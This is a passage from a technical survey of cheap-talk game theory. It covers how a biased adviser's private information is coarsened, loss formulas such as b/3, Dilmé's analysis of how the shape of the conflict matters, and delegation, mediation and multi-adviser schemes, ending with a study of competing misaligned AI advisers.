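| 0.18 to 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.345 |
| 0.51 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.755 |

A manager whose project needs 0.40 would like to get 0.44. The manager sends the third message and gets 0.345, which is 0.095 too little, because sending the fourth would result in 0.755, which is 0.315 too much.

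### How much the principal loses

If the state is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of length l, choosing the midpoint gives an average squared error of l²/12. The state falls in that interval with probability l, so the interval adds l³/12 to the loss. The N lengths average 1/N and lie symmetrically around that average in steps of 4b. Adding up the cubes gives

loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

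The first term is the loss from N equal intervals. The second is the extra loss that arises because the bias forces the intervals to be unequal. The table shows the equilibrium with the most intervals for each of four biases.

| Bias b | Largest N | Longest interval | Loss | b/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.0308 | 0.0333 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.49 | 0.0132 | 0.0133 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.26 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
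| 0.001 | 22 | 0.087 | 0.00033 | 0.00033 |

Hasani Balyani and colleagues use the same partitions as a benchmark for language models. With a bias of 0.01, the boundaries between the seven intervals are at about 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51 and 0.74.

The loss approaches b/3 because the largest N is close to 1/√(2b) when b is small, which makes each term of the formula about b/6. Even for fairly large biases, b/3 is a good approximation. The loss never exceeds b/3. It equals b/3 at each bias where the largest N changes and is slightly lower in between, but for biases below 1/4 it is always at least 86 percent of b/3.

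This loss is first-order in the bias, and Dilmé's approximation for small biases shows why. The interval containing state s has a length of about √(8bs), so with a tenth of the bias, intervals are about a third as long. The average squared error is proportional to the square of the length, so it falls to about a tenth. In state s it is about 8bs/12, and averaging over all states gives b/3 again. With a bias of 0.02, the boundaries are at 0.04, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.64, the squares of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

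The formula for the length also implies that the agent communicates low states much more precisely than high ones. In the manager's case, all projects that need more than 0.51 get the same message, and they account for about three quarters of the loss.

The agent doesn't benefit from any of this. The principal's actions are right on average, so the manager gets no more money on average than an unbiased manager would. The manager's average loss is the principal's loss plus b², or 0.0148 at a bias of 0.04. If the manager could make a binding promise to report the truth, the manager's loss would fall to 0.0016 and the principal's to zero, but cheap talk doesn't allow such a promise. Dilmé stresses that, well beyond the running example, an agent with a small bias would be better off if the principal simply knew the state.

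Communication stops altogether at b = 1/4, because two intervals are possible only if 4b is less than 1. At that bias, an agent in the lowest state wants an action of 0.25, halfway between 0, which the principal would choose if it knew the state, and 0.5, which it would choose if it didn't. So even this agent gains nothing by revealing its state. In the two-interval equilibrium, the loss rises steadily towards 1/12 as b approaches 1/4, and it stays at 1/12 for any larger bias.

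### Beyond evenly spread states and squared errors

Spector (2000), in *Pure communication between agents with close preferences*, was the first to show that close preferences lead to precise advice without relying on a formula for one example. As the two parties' preferences come to coincide, the most informative equilibrium converges to full transmission of information. Agastya, Bag and Chakraborty (2014), in *Proximate preferences and almost full revelation in the Crawford–Sobel game*, proved that the agent reveals almost everything throughout Crawford and Sobel's general 1982 model when preferences are close enough.

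That model is broad, but it does have some substantive assumptions, which Chen and colleagues list:

- The state is a single number between 0 and 1, with a smooth probability distribution.
- Both payoff functions are twice continuously differentiable, and in every state each has a single peak and curves downwards on both sides of it.
- Both parties want higher actions in higher states.
- The agent's ideal action is above the principal's in every state.
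- Everything except the state is common knowledge, including the agent's preferences.

Dilmé's paper on skewed preferences shows that without smoothness, advice can stay coarse however small the conflict is. The theorems establish that the loss vanishes, but not how fast. The rate depends partly on how the bias varies with the state, and in the running example the bias is constant.

Both theorems concern the most informative equilibrium, but there are always worse ones. Babbling is an equilibrium at every b, including zero, because neither party gains by taking the messages seriously if the other does not. In the running example, the principal's loss under babbling is 1/12 for every b.

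There are also equilibria between the two. The running example has exactly one for each number of intervals up to the maximum. With a bias of 0.04, the losses with one, two, three and four intervals are 0.0833, 0.0224, 0.0135 and 0.0132. Most of the benefit comes from moving from one interval to two, and the fourth adds almost nothing. But if the parties always used two intervals, the loss would never fall below 1/48, or about 0.021, even with no bias. Dilmé shows that for the loss to shrink in proportion to the bias, the number of messages in use has to grow as fast as 1/√b.

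### Why the parties might end up in the best equilibrium

The obvious reason to expect the most informative equilibrium is that both parties prefer it. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, explains that under a regularity condition, both parties' average payoffs rise with the number of intervals and, for a fixed number of intervals, fall as the bias b rises. The condition applies to partitions built upwards from zero, with the agent at each boundary indifferent between the intervals on either side. It requires that a longer first interval make every later boundary higher. The running example satisfies this condition.

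Chen and colleagues do not find this reason compelling, because the agent chooses its message after seeing the state, and by then it may prefer a worse equilibrium. For example, a manager whose project needs 0.46 wants 0.50. The principal grants 0.50 under babbling but only 0.345 with four intervals.

The usual methods for ruling out implausible equilibria don't help. They reject equilibria that depend on the principal interpreting an unexpected message unreasonably, but messages don't directly affect payoffs, so a babbling agent can send every message at random and leave none unexpected. The economist Joseph Farrell proposed a stricter test, which assumes that new messages are always available and that the principal must believe one if the agents it describes, and no others, would gain from sending it. This test is too strict for the running example, where it rejects every equilibrium whenever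 there are several.

Chen and colleagues propose a milder test called "no incentive to separate". An equilibrium passes if the agent in the lowest state does at least as well as it would if the principal knew its state. Because the agent is tempted to overstate, the principal has little reason to doubt an agent that claims to be in the lowest state.

In the running example, an agent in state 0 wants the action b, so an action of 0 misses its ideal by b. In equilibrium the agent gets l/2, the midpoint of a first interval of length l. The test therefore requires l/2 to be at most 2b, so l can be at most 4b. If the first interval is longer than that, another would fit below it, so the equilibrium doesn't have the maximum number of intervals. With a bias of 0.04, the limit is 0.16. The equilibria with one, two and three intervals have first intervals of length 1, 0.42 and 0.173, so all three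 fail, the last only narrowly. The four-interval equilibrium has a first interval of length 0.01 and passes.

Chen and colleagues prove that an equilibrium with the maximum number of intervals always passes, and that under the regularity condition no other equilibrium does. They also give several reasons why the test is a sensible one:

- **Limited proof.** Suppose the agent can prove that the state is no higher than it really is. An agent in the lowest state would use such a proof to escape from any equilibrium that fails the test. The opposite power, to prove that the state is no lower than it is, would have a much larger effect. The agent in the highest state would prove it, then the next highest, and so on until nothing remained hidden.
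- **Honest and naive players.** Suppose there is a small chance that the agent always tells the truth, and a small chance that the principal believes whatever it hears. As both chances shrink to zero, the equilibria that remain pass the test.
- **A cost of lying.** The same happens if the agent dislikes lying, more so the bigger the lie, and this dislike shrinks to zero.

The arguments about honest players and lying costs apply only to equilibria in which the agent never sends a lower message in a higher state. Without that restriction, in a version with finitely many states, messages and actions, any equilibrium, including babbling, can survive a vanishing chance of honest and naive players. Chen and colleagues don't know whether the same is true of lying costs. They also leave open the case in which the bias points upwards in some states and downwards in others, because it is then unclear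 which state should count as the lowest.

*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) builds the restriction into the game. The messages have a natural order, as "low" and "high" do, and both parties respect it. Under the regularity condition, repeatedly removing strategies that are never better than some alternative, and sometimes worse, leaves only the most informative outcome. Players who keep adjusting to each other also reach this outcome.

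Suppose the bias is 0.1, there are two messages, and the agent starts by saying "high" in every state, which is babbling. The principal responds to "high" with 0.5 and, because the messages have an order, takes an unexpected "low" to mean state 0. The agent now does better to say "low" when the state is below 0.15. The principal adjusts its two actions to 0.075 and 0.575, which moves the agent's cut-off to 0.225, then to 0.2625, and eventually to 0.3, the boundary in the best equilibrium. If the agent starts by always saying "low", the cut-off falls to 0.65, then to 0.475, and eventually to 0.3. In both cases, each round of adjustment halves the distance to 0.3.

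If there are more messages than the equilibrium needs, an agent with an upward bias ends up using only the highest ones. With ten grades available and a bias of 0.1, the agent would use only the top two.

So babbling is fragile when words have a shared order, both parties know the direction of the agent's bias, and they have time to adjust. If any of these conditions is missing, there is less reason to expect a loss near b/3.

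### When there are only a few messages

So far the agent could send as many different messages as it liked. Many real advisers have a fixed vocabulary, such as five stars or three warning levels, so even an unbiased agent has to group states together. *Voronoi languages* (Jäger, Metzger and Riedel, 2011) studies this case when the agent and principal have the same payoffs. In a strict equilibrium, where each party would lose by changing its plan, the principal interprets each word as one typical state, and the agent uses the word whose interpretation is closest to the true state. This divides the states into cells that form a Voronoi tessellation. Some of these languages are stable but inefficient.

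In *Distorted Voronoi Languages*, Förster and Riedel (2011) add a constant bias. The agent now picks the word whose interpretation is closest to the true state plus the bias, while the principal still interprets each word as the best estimate of the states for which the agent uses it. They show that the strict equilibria are exactly the languages of this kind that use every word. In their simplest example, states are evenly spread from 0 to 1 and the words are "left" and "right". With a bias of 0.1, the agent says "left" for states up to 0.3 instead of 0.5, and the principal interprets the words as 0.15 and 0.65. Once the bias reaches 1/4, no equilibrium uses both words.

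They also state that an equilibrium using every word exists whenever the bias is small enough, for any finite vocabulary and for states with several dimensions. Their proof has a gap. They choose the interpretations that minimize the principal's loss once the agent has adapted to them, and assume these are also the best estimates. In the two-word example with a bias of 0.1, this method gives interpretations of 0.26 and 0.74 and a boundary at 0.4, but the average states behind the two words are then 0.2 and 0.7. The principal would want to change its interpretations, so this isn't an equilibrium.

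In the running example, the interval formula implies that an equilibrium using all N words exists whenever the bias b is below 1/(2N(N − 1)). This limit is 0.025 for five words and about 0.0056 for ten, so an equilibrium with more words requires a smaller bias.

Within that limit, the bias does little damage. With five words, the principal loses at least 1/300, or about 0.0033, even if the parties agree perfectly. A bias of b adds b²(N² − 1)/3, which is 0.0008 when b is 0.01 and 0.000008 when b is 0.001. Compared with the best the parties could do with the same words, the loss is second-order in the bias. It becomes first-order when the agent has so many messages that the bias, rather than the vocabulary, limits how precise the advice can be.

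When the state has more than one dimension, even a large bias can be harmless. In another of Förster and Riedel's examples, the state is a point in a square and there are again two words. If the words divide the square into left and right, a vertical bias of any size does no harm, because neither word carries information about height.

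## How the shape of the conflict sets the rate of loss

The loss of about b/3 applies to an agent who wants the same extra amount in every state. In most real conflicts, the extra amount varies. A project manager might ask for far too much when a project is large and for almost the right amount when it is small. Dilmé's *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest* shows how to calculate the loss for nearly any such pattern, provided the conflict is small.

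In Dilmé's model, the agent's ideal action in state s is s + βb(s), where β is the size of the conflict and b(s) is its shape. The shape is positive where the agent wants a higher action than the principal and negative where it wants a lower one. A constant bias of β has the shape b(s) = 1. The state has density f(s), so some states can be more likely than others. Losses are still squared errors.

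### How coarseness builds up

When the bias is the same in every state, the lengths of the agent's intervals shrink in proportion to the square root of the bias. Dilmé therefore measures imprecision by the coarseness of communication, c(s), which is the squared length of the interval containing s, divided by β. As β shrinks, the coarseness in the best equilibrium approaches a fixed curve, whose slope follows from a short argument.

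Suppose all states are equally likely and two neighbouring intervals meet at t, the lower of length L and the upper of length U. The agent's indifference at t now gives U − L = 4βb(t), where a constant bias gave U − L = 4b.

1. Multiplying both sides by U + L gives U² − L² = 4βb(t)(U + L).
2. Dividing by β shows that coarseness rises by 4b(t)(U + L) from one interval to the next.
3. The midpoints of the two intervals are (U + L)/2 apart, so coarseness rises by 8b(t) per unit of s.

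In the limit,

c′(s) = 8b(s).

Messages therefore become vaguer in the direction in which the agent pulls.

When some states are likelier than others, the principal no longer responds to a message with the midpoint of its interval, but leans towards the likelier end. The lean is about βc(s)f′(s)/(12f(s)), and Dilmé treats it as a bias of the principal's own. If higher states are likelier, the principal leans upwards, which partly satisfies an agent who wants more. Only the difference between the two biases affects the agent's incentives, so the general equation is

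c′(s) = 8(b(s) − c(s)f′(s)/(12f(s))).

The average squared error within an interval is still about a twelfth of its squared length, so

loss ≈ β × the average of c(s)/12,

with each state weighted by its likelihood. The agent's own average loss is the same to this degree of approximation.

For any fixed shape, then, the loss is first-order in β, with a constant of proportionality that depends on the shape and on the density of states. With b(s) = 1, the loss is β/3 if states are equally likely and about 0.27β if the density rises linearly from zero. If the density instead falls linearly to zero, the agent communicates more coarsely in every state than when states are equally likely, but the loss is again β/3 because the states the agent describes most vaguely are also the rarest.

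### The communicable state

The equation gives the slope of the coarseness curve but not its height. Many curves have that slope, and the higher ones correspond to equilibria with fewer and longer intervals. Since a squared length cannot be negative, the best equilibrium follows the lowest curve that never drops below zero. That curve touches zero at what Dilmé calls the communicable state. The agent can describe states near this one very precisely.

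The curve can touch zero at state 0 if the agent doesn't pull downwards there, and at state 1 if the agent doesn't pull upwards there. Elsewhere, it can touch zero only at agreement states, where the bias is zero, and only if the bias around them is outward, meaning that the agent prefers actions further from the agreement state than the principal does. If the bias is inward, so that the agent prefers actions closer to the agreement state, coarseness peaks there, and the parties may communicate least precisely at a state where they agree.

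### The same average conflict, three different losses

The three shapes below have the same average size, 1/4, and all states are equally likely. The last column gives the exact loss in the best equilibrium when β is 0.16. At that value, the first case is the familiar manager with a constant bias of 0.04.

| Shape b(s) | Direction | Coarseness c(s) | Loss for small β | Loss at β = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
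| 1/4 | always upward | 2s | β/12 | 0.0132 |
| 1/2 − s | inward, towards 1/2 | 4s(1 − s) | β/18 | 0.0087 |
| s − 1/2 | outward, away from 1/2 | 4(s − 1/2)² | β/36 | 0.0037 |

The inward manager prefers moderate budgets, and asks for too much when a project is small and too little when it is large. At β = 0.16, this manager uses four messages, with boundaries at about 0.13, 0.50 and 0.87. The two middle intervals are long, and the shorter intervals, which give more precise messages, are at the ends, where the conflict is greatest. The outward manager exaggerates in both directions. The lowest interval runs from 0 to 0.27, the next to 0.39 and the next to 0.45, followed by infinitely many shorter ones approaching 0.5. The intervals above 0.5 mirror those below it.

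If the agent set the budget directly, the loss would be the average squared bias, which is β²/16 for the constant shape and β²/12 for the other two. The constant bias would therefore do the least damage, although it does the most when the agent only gives advice.

To see why position matters so much, take an agent who pulls upwards in every state, again with equally likely states. Coarseness starts from zero at state 0 and accumulates, so a conflict in state s makes communication vaguer in every state above s. Those states are a share 1 − s of the total, and the loss works out as

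loss ≈ (2β/3) × the average of b(s)(1 − s).

A conflict near state 0 therefore spoils almost all communication, while one near state 1 spoils very little. An outward bias is relatively harmless because it is smallest at the communicable state, where conflict does the most damage. An inward bias is largest at the communicable state, but it changes direction further from that state, and coarseness then falls again.

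The same reasoning can help decide who should advise whom. Dilmé imagines a project on which one worker finds out how much effort is needed and another decides how much both will put in. Both want effort to match the need, but one minds effort slightly more than the other. If the worker who minds it less gives the advice, the bias is upward and grows with the state, as in b(s) = s, and the loss is β/9. If they swap roles, the bias becomes −s, the communicable state moves to 1, where the conflict is largest, and the loss doubles to 2β/9. More generally, Dilmé proves that when states are equally likely, a bias that increases with the state never does more harm than its exact reverse.

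### Where inward and outward conflicts come from

Inward and outward biases can arise even between people who want the same thing. *Confidence and competence in communication* (Kawamura, 2015) models an adviser whose information is either right or pure noise, and who disagrees with the principal about how likely it is to be right. An overconfident adviser thinks the principal reacts too weakly to the advice and so exaggerates it, which makes the bias outward. An underconfident adviser thinks the principal reacts too strongly and so understates it, which makes the bias inward. If the principal believes the information is right with probability 0.50 and the adviser puts it at 0.58, Kawamura's equations give exactly the same intervals as the outward manager's at β = 0.16. If the adviser puts it at 0.42, they give the inward manager's intervals.

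Kawamura also finds that a little overconfidence can improve the advice of someone who already has a constant bias. Overconfidence makes the bias smaller in low states and larger in high ones, and Dilmé's formula suggests that this change reduces the loss. For example, changing a constant bias of 1/4 to s/2 leaves the average bias the same but cuts the loss from β/12 to β/18.

When the adviser is underconfident, more messages can make the principal worse off, contrary to the usual assumption. Suppose the principal is certain that the information is right and the adviser gives it a probability of 0.55. In the equilibrium with three messages, "not sure" covers everything from 1/12 to 11/12, and the principal's loss is 0.048. With two messages, the adviser has to say "low" or "high", and the loss falls to 0.021. This is a large conflict, equivalent to an inward bias with β = 0.45. When the adviser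 is overconfident, Kawamura proves that both parties always do better in an equilibrium with more messages.

A conflict can also be outward because the principal bears costs that the agent ignores. In *Communication in the Shadow of Catastrophe*, Deimen and Szalay (2024) study a principal who pays to adapt to new circumstances, so the disagreement grows with the size of the change needed. They find that widening the range of possible states lowers the payoffs from communication.

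In electricity supply, the principal's side can move the agreement state by changing the tariff. *Pricing for Information Revelation in Demand Response* (Munif, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models households that tell an operator how urgently they need power, after which the operator decides how much each one gets. The operator counts the cost of generation as well as the households' benefit, so a household's ideal consumption rises more steeply with its need than the operator's ideal does. The tariff is a transfer, so it doesn't affect the operator's measure of welfare, but it does affect how much power households want and hence the level of need at which the two sides agree. There is no limit to the number of messages a household can use if that level lies within the range of possible needs, but the number is finite if it lies outside, where the bias has the same direction at every level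 of need.

In simulations with three groups of households, a tariff 1 percent above the best one cut the number of usable messages to nine, five and four. But Munif and colleagues warn that the number of messages is a poor guide to welfare, since many may be crowded around the point of agreement. At the best tariff, two messages delivered 71 percent of the possible gain from communication, and twelve delivered 99 percent.

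In all these cases the conflict varies with something that only the agent knows. How a conflict varies with something both parties can see matters much less. In each visible circumstance the bias is constant and the loss is about a third of it, so the average loss is about a third of the average bias however the bias varies across circumstances, as long as it never exceeds 1/4. The variation still has some effect because the number of intervals changes in jumps.

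Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, show how a principal can exploit those jumps. In their model, a regional manager wants to expand more than headquarters does, especially when demand is strong, and headquarters can commission a public study of demand before asking the manager for advice. Headquarters cannot use the study to change the average conflict, but it can choose how the conflict is spread across the study's possible reports. In their main example, a study that fully reveals demand would leave the manager with five usable messages after weak-demand news and none that convey anything after strong-demand news. The best study is vaguer and allows four messages after one report and two after the other. In the cases they computed, studies that skip an intermediate number of messages like this reduced the principal's loss by up to about 10 percent.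 The hidden variation in the table above changes the loss threefold.

### When less conflict makes advice worse

If the bias is inward, bringing the agent's goals closer to the principal's in some states can increase the loss. Dilmé's main example is a central bank. The private sector is the principal and chooses how much to invest. The bank is the agent and knows the state, which is the level of investment that suits the economy at present. The bank also cares about a long-run goal, say 3/5, so it wants investment to lie between the state and 3/5. If b(s) = 3/5 − s and states are equally likely, the coarseness is 4.8s − 4s², which rises from 0 at state 0 to 1.44 at state 3/5, then falls to 0.8 at state 1.

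Now a new governor takes over who is as biased as the old one in states below 3/5 but only half as biased above. Coarseness still reaches 1.44, but above 3/5 it falls at half the old rate and ends at 1.12 instead of 0.8. The average loss rises from 0.0889β to 0.0924β, even though the new governor disagrees with the private sector less in some states and never disagrees more.

Take two neighbouring intervals above 3/5 that meet at t. For the bank to report honestly, it must be indifferent between their two messages in state t. The upper interval is shorter, so its action is closer to t, but that action is above t and the bank wants slightly less investment than t. Under the old governor, these two effects balanced. The new governor wants an investment closer to t and would report the upper message. To restore indifference, the upper interval has to be longer, so that its action is further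 from t. The conflict below 3/5 has already fixed the length of the intervals around 3/5, and from there the intervals shorten by less from one to the next than they did before.

Other partial changes to the same conflict have very different effects:

| Change to the bias | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0889β |
| Halved above 3/5 | 0.0924β |
| Almost eliminated above 3/5 | 0.0960β |
| Halved below 3/5 | 0.0409β |
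| Cut to 4/9 below 3/5 | 0.0356β |
| Almost eliminated below 3/5 | 0.0462β |
| Halved in every state | 0.0444β |

Halving the bias only below 3/5 is better than halving it everywhere, because the remaining conflict in high states helps bring coarseness back down. But cutting the bias in low states helps only until that bias falls to 4/9 of its original size. At that point, coarseness at state 1 reaches zero, and the communicable state jumps from 0 to 1. From then on, the conflict above 3/5 fixes the coarseness at 3/5, and the conflict below 3/5 brings coarseness down towards state 0. Reducing the low-state bias further therefore makes advice worse.

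Dilmé's general result holds for any density. If the communicable state stays fixed, reducing the bias where it points towards that state makes communication coarser or leaves it unchanged in every state, while reducing it where it points away makes communication finer or leaves it unchanged. The paradox therefore cannot arise when the bias has the same direction in every state, because such a bias always points away from the communicable state, or when the bias is outward around a single agreement state. It can arise only if the agent pulls upwards in some states and downwards in others, and the correction treats those states unequally.

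Shrinking the bias by the same factor in every state always reduces the loss. Coarseness is proportional to the bias, so halving the bias everywhere halves both the coarseness in each state and the loss.

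## Delegation, mediation and several advisers

The principal can also reduce the loss without changing the agent's goals, by changing who decides or how many agents it consults. If an agent has a constant bias b of 0.01, the principal's loss is 0.0001 when the agent sets the action itself and about 0.0033 (b/3) when the agent only gives advice, which is about 33 times as much. The ratio is about 1/(3b), so it grows as their goals converge. With a bias of 0.001, the loss from advice is more than 300 times the loss from delegation.

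### Why handing over the decision works

A manager who sets budgets won't go above their own ideal, because a higher budget would hurt the manager too. Every budget is therefore b too high but otherwise follows the state exactly. An adviser has no such stopping point, because they expect the principal to discount any precise report, so they can only be vague. With a bias of 0.01, the manager's budgets are always 0.01 too high, while a principal who keeps the decision and relies on advice sets budgets that are right on average but typically miss by about 0.057.

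The manager also prefers to decide, because the manager's loss is zero when deciding and about b/3 + b² when advising. Delegation also avoids bad equilibria such as babbling, because the manager has one best action in each state.

In the running example, delegation is better than the best advice at every bias for which advice conveys anything. Advice becomes useless at a bias of 0.25, but delegation remains better than acting alone until the bias reaches 0.289. According to *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders* (Ambrus and Lu, 2013), Wouter Dessein showed more generally in 2002 that delegating to an expert can be strictly better than the best outcome from consulting that expert, and is better if the expert's bias is small enough.

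Dilmé's approximation suggests that this result doesn't require a constant bias. For any fixed shape of conflict, the principal's loss is proportional to the conflict's size β under advice and to β² under delegation, so delegation is better once β is small enough.

### A cap on the agent's choices

The principal can do slightly better by letting the manager choose any budget up to a cap k. In states above k − b, the manager wants more than k and settles for the cap. The average loss is

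b²(k − b) + (b³ + (1 − k)³)/3,

where the first term comes from the states in which the manager gets their ideal and the second from the states at the cap. Raising the cap changes this loss at the rate b² − (1 − k)², which is zero when k = 1 − b. At that cap the loss is b² − 4b³/3.

The cap is set at 1 − b because that is what the principal would choose on learning that the manager had reached it. A manager who asks for the maximum must have a project that needs between 1 − 2b and 1, and the average of those needs is 1 − b.

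With a bias of 0.01, the cap is 0.99 and cuts the loss by little more than 1 percent. The reduction grows with the bias, to a third at 0.25, and the cap keeps delegation worthwhile until the bias reaches 0.5.

### What a neutral go-between can add

A principal who wants to keep the decision might instead try to improve communication with the agent. The parties could talk for several rounds, use a noisy channel, or hire a neutral mediator, who hears the agent's report in private and then recommends an action to the principal. Alonso and Rantakari (2022) explain in *The art of brevity* that any equilibrium outcome the parties can reach by any of these methods can also be reached with a mediator to whom the agent tells the truth and whose recommendations the principal wants to follow.

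Mediation can help because the agent dislikes risk. If the mediator makes its recommendations less predictable when they favour the agent on average, the agent has less reason to exaggerate.

Goltsman, Hörner, Pavlov and Squintani worked out the best possible mediation for the running example in 2009. Alonso and Rantakari extend their method to other conflicts, and one of their formulas gives the limit in four steps:

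1. In the running example, if one way of communicating gives the principal a higher average payoff than another, an agent in state 0 gains three times as much from the change as the principal does.
2. Under babbling the action is 0.5, so an agent in state 0 loses (1/2 − b)² and the principal loses 1/12 on average.
3. No scheme can reduce that agent's loss below zero. The agent can therefore gain at most (1/2 − b)² over babbling, and the principal at most a third of that.
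4. So the principal's loss is at least 1/12 − (1/2 − b)²/3, which simplifies to b(1 − b)/3.

This floor is still first-order in the bias. The same steps show that a mediator improves little on the best unmediated equilibrium. If that equilibrium's first interval has length l, the principal's loss is b(1 − b)/3 + (l/2 − b)²/3. Since l is never more than 4b, a mediator can save at most b²/3 out of a loss of roughly b/3. When the bias is 0.02, the first interval is 0.04 long, so a mediator saves nothing.

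| Bias b | Agent decides | Agent decides up to the cap | Best advice | Best mediated advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00010 | 0.00010 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 | 0.0132 | 0.0128 |
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |

Mediation is most useful when the conflict is moderate. At a bias of 0.25, where ordinary advice conveys no information, mediation does as well as delegation without a cap. But delegation with the cap does better than mediation at every bias below 0.5.

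Alonso and Rantakari prove that a mediator can never help the principal when the conflict is zero in one state and grows steadily on either side of it, as it does with the manager who exaggerates in both directions. If that manager's bias is β(s − 1/2), their method shows that the loss from advice is exactly β/(12(3 + 4β)), and no form of talk can lower it. The loss from delegation is β²/12, so advice becomes the better choice once β exceeds 1/4. At that threshold the average size of the conflict is only about 0.06, far below the 0.25 at which a constant bias makes advice useless, so how small a conflict must be for delegation to be better depends on the form of the conflict.

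### When delegating is a mistake

The case for delegation depends on the principal keeping its promise not to overrule the manager. When the manager picks s + b, the choice reveals s, and the principal would then like to subtract b. A manager who expects this will ask for more than s + b, and the two are back in the advice game. With a bias of 0.01, a principal who can't commit to leaving the manager's choice alone loses about 0.0032 more per decision than one who can.

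The case also assumes that the bias is small in every state. If a manager's bias is 0.01 in 99 states out of 100 and 0.5 in the remaining one, the average bias is still below 0.015, but the expected loss from delegation rises from 0.0001 to 0.0026. Nearly all of that loss comes from the rare state.

An agent free to choose any action can also take actions that no adviser could persuade the principal to take. In the best advice equilibrium at a bias of 0.01, no message leads the principal to choose an action above 0.87. Without a cap, an agent that turned out to want an action of 5 could take it. The cap reduces the principal's loss by 1 percent in the running example, but it also limits the damage if the principal has misjudged the agent.

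Finally, with squared-error losses, the principal can absorb the manager's mistakes. Suppose instead that any budget more than 0.005 above the need bankrupts the firm, and that the manager doesn't mind bankruptcy. The manager's ideal budget is still only 0.01 above the principal's, but choosing it would bankrupt the firm on the first project. The two parties' payoffs therefore differ greatly even though their ideal budgets are close. A cap offers little protection because the budget that would cause bankruptcy depends on the state, which only the manager sees.

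### A second adviser

A principal can sometimes do better than delegating by keeping the decision and asking two agents who both know the state. If two managers both want too large a budget, the principal can promise to believe the lower of their two reports. Neither manager can then gain by lying, because overstating has no effect while the other tells the truth, and understating lowers the budget. Both report honestly, and the principal's loss is zero however large the biases are.

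Managers with opposite biases need a different rule. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, build on Marco Battaglini's 2002 results to show that full revelation is an equilibrium whenever the sizes of the two biases add up to at most half the width of the range of states. In the running example, that allows biases of up to 0.25 in each direction.

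However, the principal may have to respond to a small disagreement by choosing an action far from both reports. Suppose one manager wants an action 0.01 higher than the principal does, the other wants one 0.01 lower, and they report 0.401 and 0.400 respectively. The principal can't tell which of them is lying. If the state is 0.400, the first manager is exaggerating, and any action between 0.400 and 0.420 would reward the lie. If the state is 0.401, the second manager is understating, and any action between 0.381 and 0.401 would reward that lie. To deter both lies, the principal must choose an action at least 0.019 away from both reports, although they differ by only 0.001.

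In theory this is acceptable, because honest managers who see the state perfectly never disagree, so the principal can believe anything after a mismatch. But if the managers' observations are even slightly off, they will disagree constantly, and a sensible principal will choose something near their reports. The rule for two managers who both want too much has a similar weakness. With imperfect observations, an honest report may lower the budget by mistake, so each manager would do better to overstate.

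Battaglini found a more natural method for decisions with several dimensions. Each adviser reports only on matters where its interests coincide with the principal's. Ambrus and Takahashi give the example of a budget divided among education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst favours education and a right-wing analyst favours the military, so the principal asks the left-wing analyst how much the military needs and the right-wing analyst how much education needs. Neither analyst can use their report to promote their own cause. If there is no limit on spending, the principal never has to interpret an impossible pair of reports.

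With a fixed budget, the two reports can add up to more than the total, and the principal has to decide what to believe. Ambrus and Takahashi examine equilibria in which nearly matching reports lead to nearly the same action as matching ones. They prove that if the possible states form a two-dimensional region with a smooth edge, no such equilibrium fully reveals the state unless both biases point in exactly the same direction, however small the biases are. On a disc, two advisers whose biases point in different directions can fully reveal the state even if each bias is as large as the radius, but only if the principal may react sharply to tiny disagreements between their reports.

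### Splitting the answer between two advisers

A principal may lose little even when advisers don't reveal everything. Ambrus and Lu show how two advisers with imperfect information can come very close to full revelation if the range of states is large compared with their biases. Their method, which is easy to follow with decimal digits, gives each adviser only half of the answer.

The range from 0 to 1 can be divided into 100 cells of width 0.01. If the state is 0.437, its first two decimal digits are 4 and 3. The first adviser reports the second digit, 3. The second adviser reports the last digit of 4 + 3, which is 7. The principal subtracts 3 from 7 to get 4, learns that the state lies between 0.43 and 0.44, and chooses 0.435.

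If the first adviser says 4 instead of 3, the principal works out a first digit of 3 and chooses 0.345. If the second says 8 instead of 7, the principal chooses 0.535. Any lie by a single adviser moves the action by at least 0.09, so lying does not help an adviser who wants to move it by 0.01. The loss is about 0.000008, a twelfth of the loss from delegation. Finer versions reduce the loss further, to about 0.00000002 with 47 messages for each adviser.

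Ambrus and Lu prove that this kind of equilibrium survives if each adviser occasionally sees an unrelated number instead of the state. Every pair of messages has a normal meaning, so the principal never has to interpret an unexpected one. Honest advisers strictly prefer to tell the truth, and a small chance of error doesn't change that preference.

Constant small errors are more damaging. If the first adviser sees 0.4399 and the second sees 0.4401, they report 3 and 8, and the principal chooses 0.535. Advisers who see a state near the edge of a cell will therefore second-guess each other, and their adjustments can spread until the whole scheme fails. Ambrus and Lu don't know how much two advisers can reveal in a single round under such errors. For some kinds of error, they repair the scheme by adding a second round. In the first round, the first adviser announces a division into cells, one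 of which covers exactly the range where the second adviser's observation can lie. Both advisers then report their digits in the second round.

The scheme also relies on the advisers acting separately. If both want 0.01 more and can coordinate, they can report the digits of a state 0.01 higher, and the principal won't notice.

### Competing advisers with different biases

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether several misaligned AI models can together serve a user as well as one perfectly aligned model. One of their examples is a doctor who consults medical models from drug companies. Each model's payoff increases with good treatment, but also with sales of its own company's drugs. The companies gain sales at each other's expense, so if they all take part, the effects of sales cancel out and the models' average payoff matches the doctor's.

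Their central condition generalises this. It applies uniform closeness to a mixture of advisers instead of a single one. Some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, must be within ε of the user's payoff for every action and state, apart from a constant. Geometrically, the user's payoff function must lie in or near the convex hull of the advisers' payoff functions, which is the set of all such averages.

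In the running example, advisers with opposite biases can satisfy the condition better than advisers with smaller biases in the same direction. An adviser biased upwards by 0.3 and another biased downwards by 0.1 satisfy it exactly, with weights of 1/4 and 3/4. Two advisers who are both biased upwards by 0.01 do not satisfy it exactly, and their ε is 0.02.

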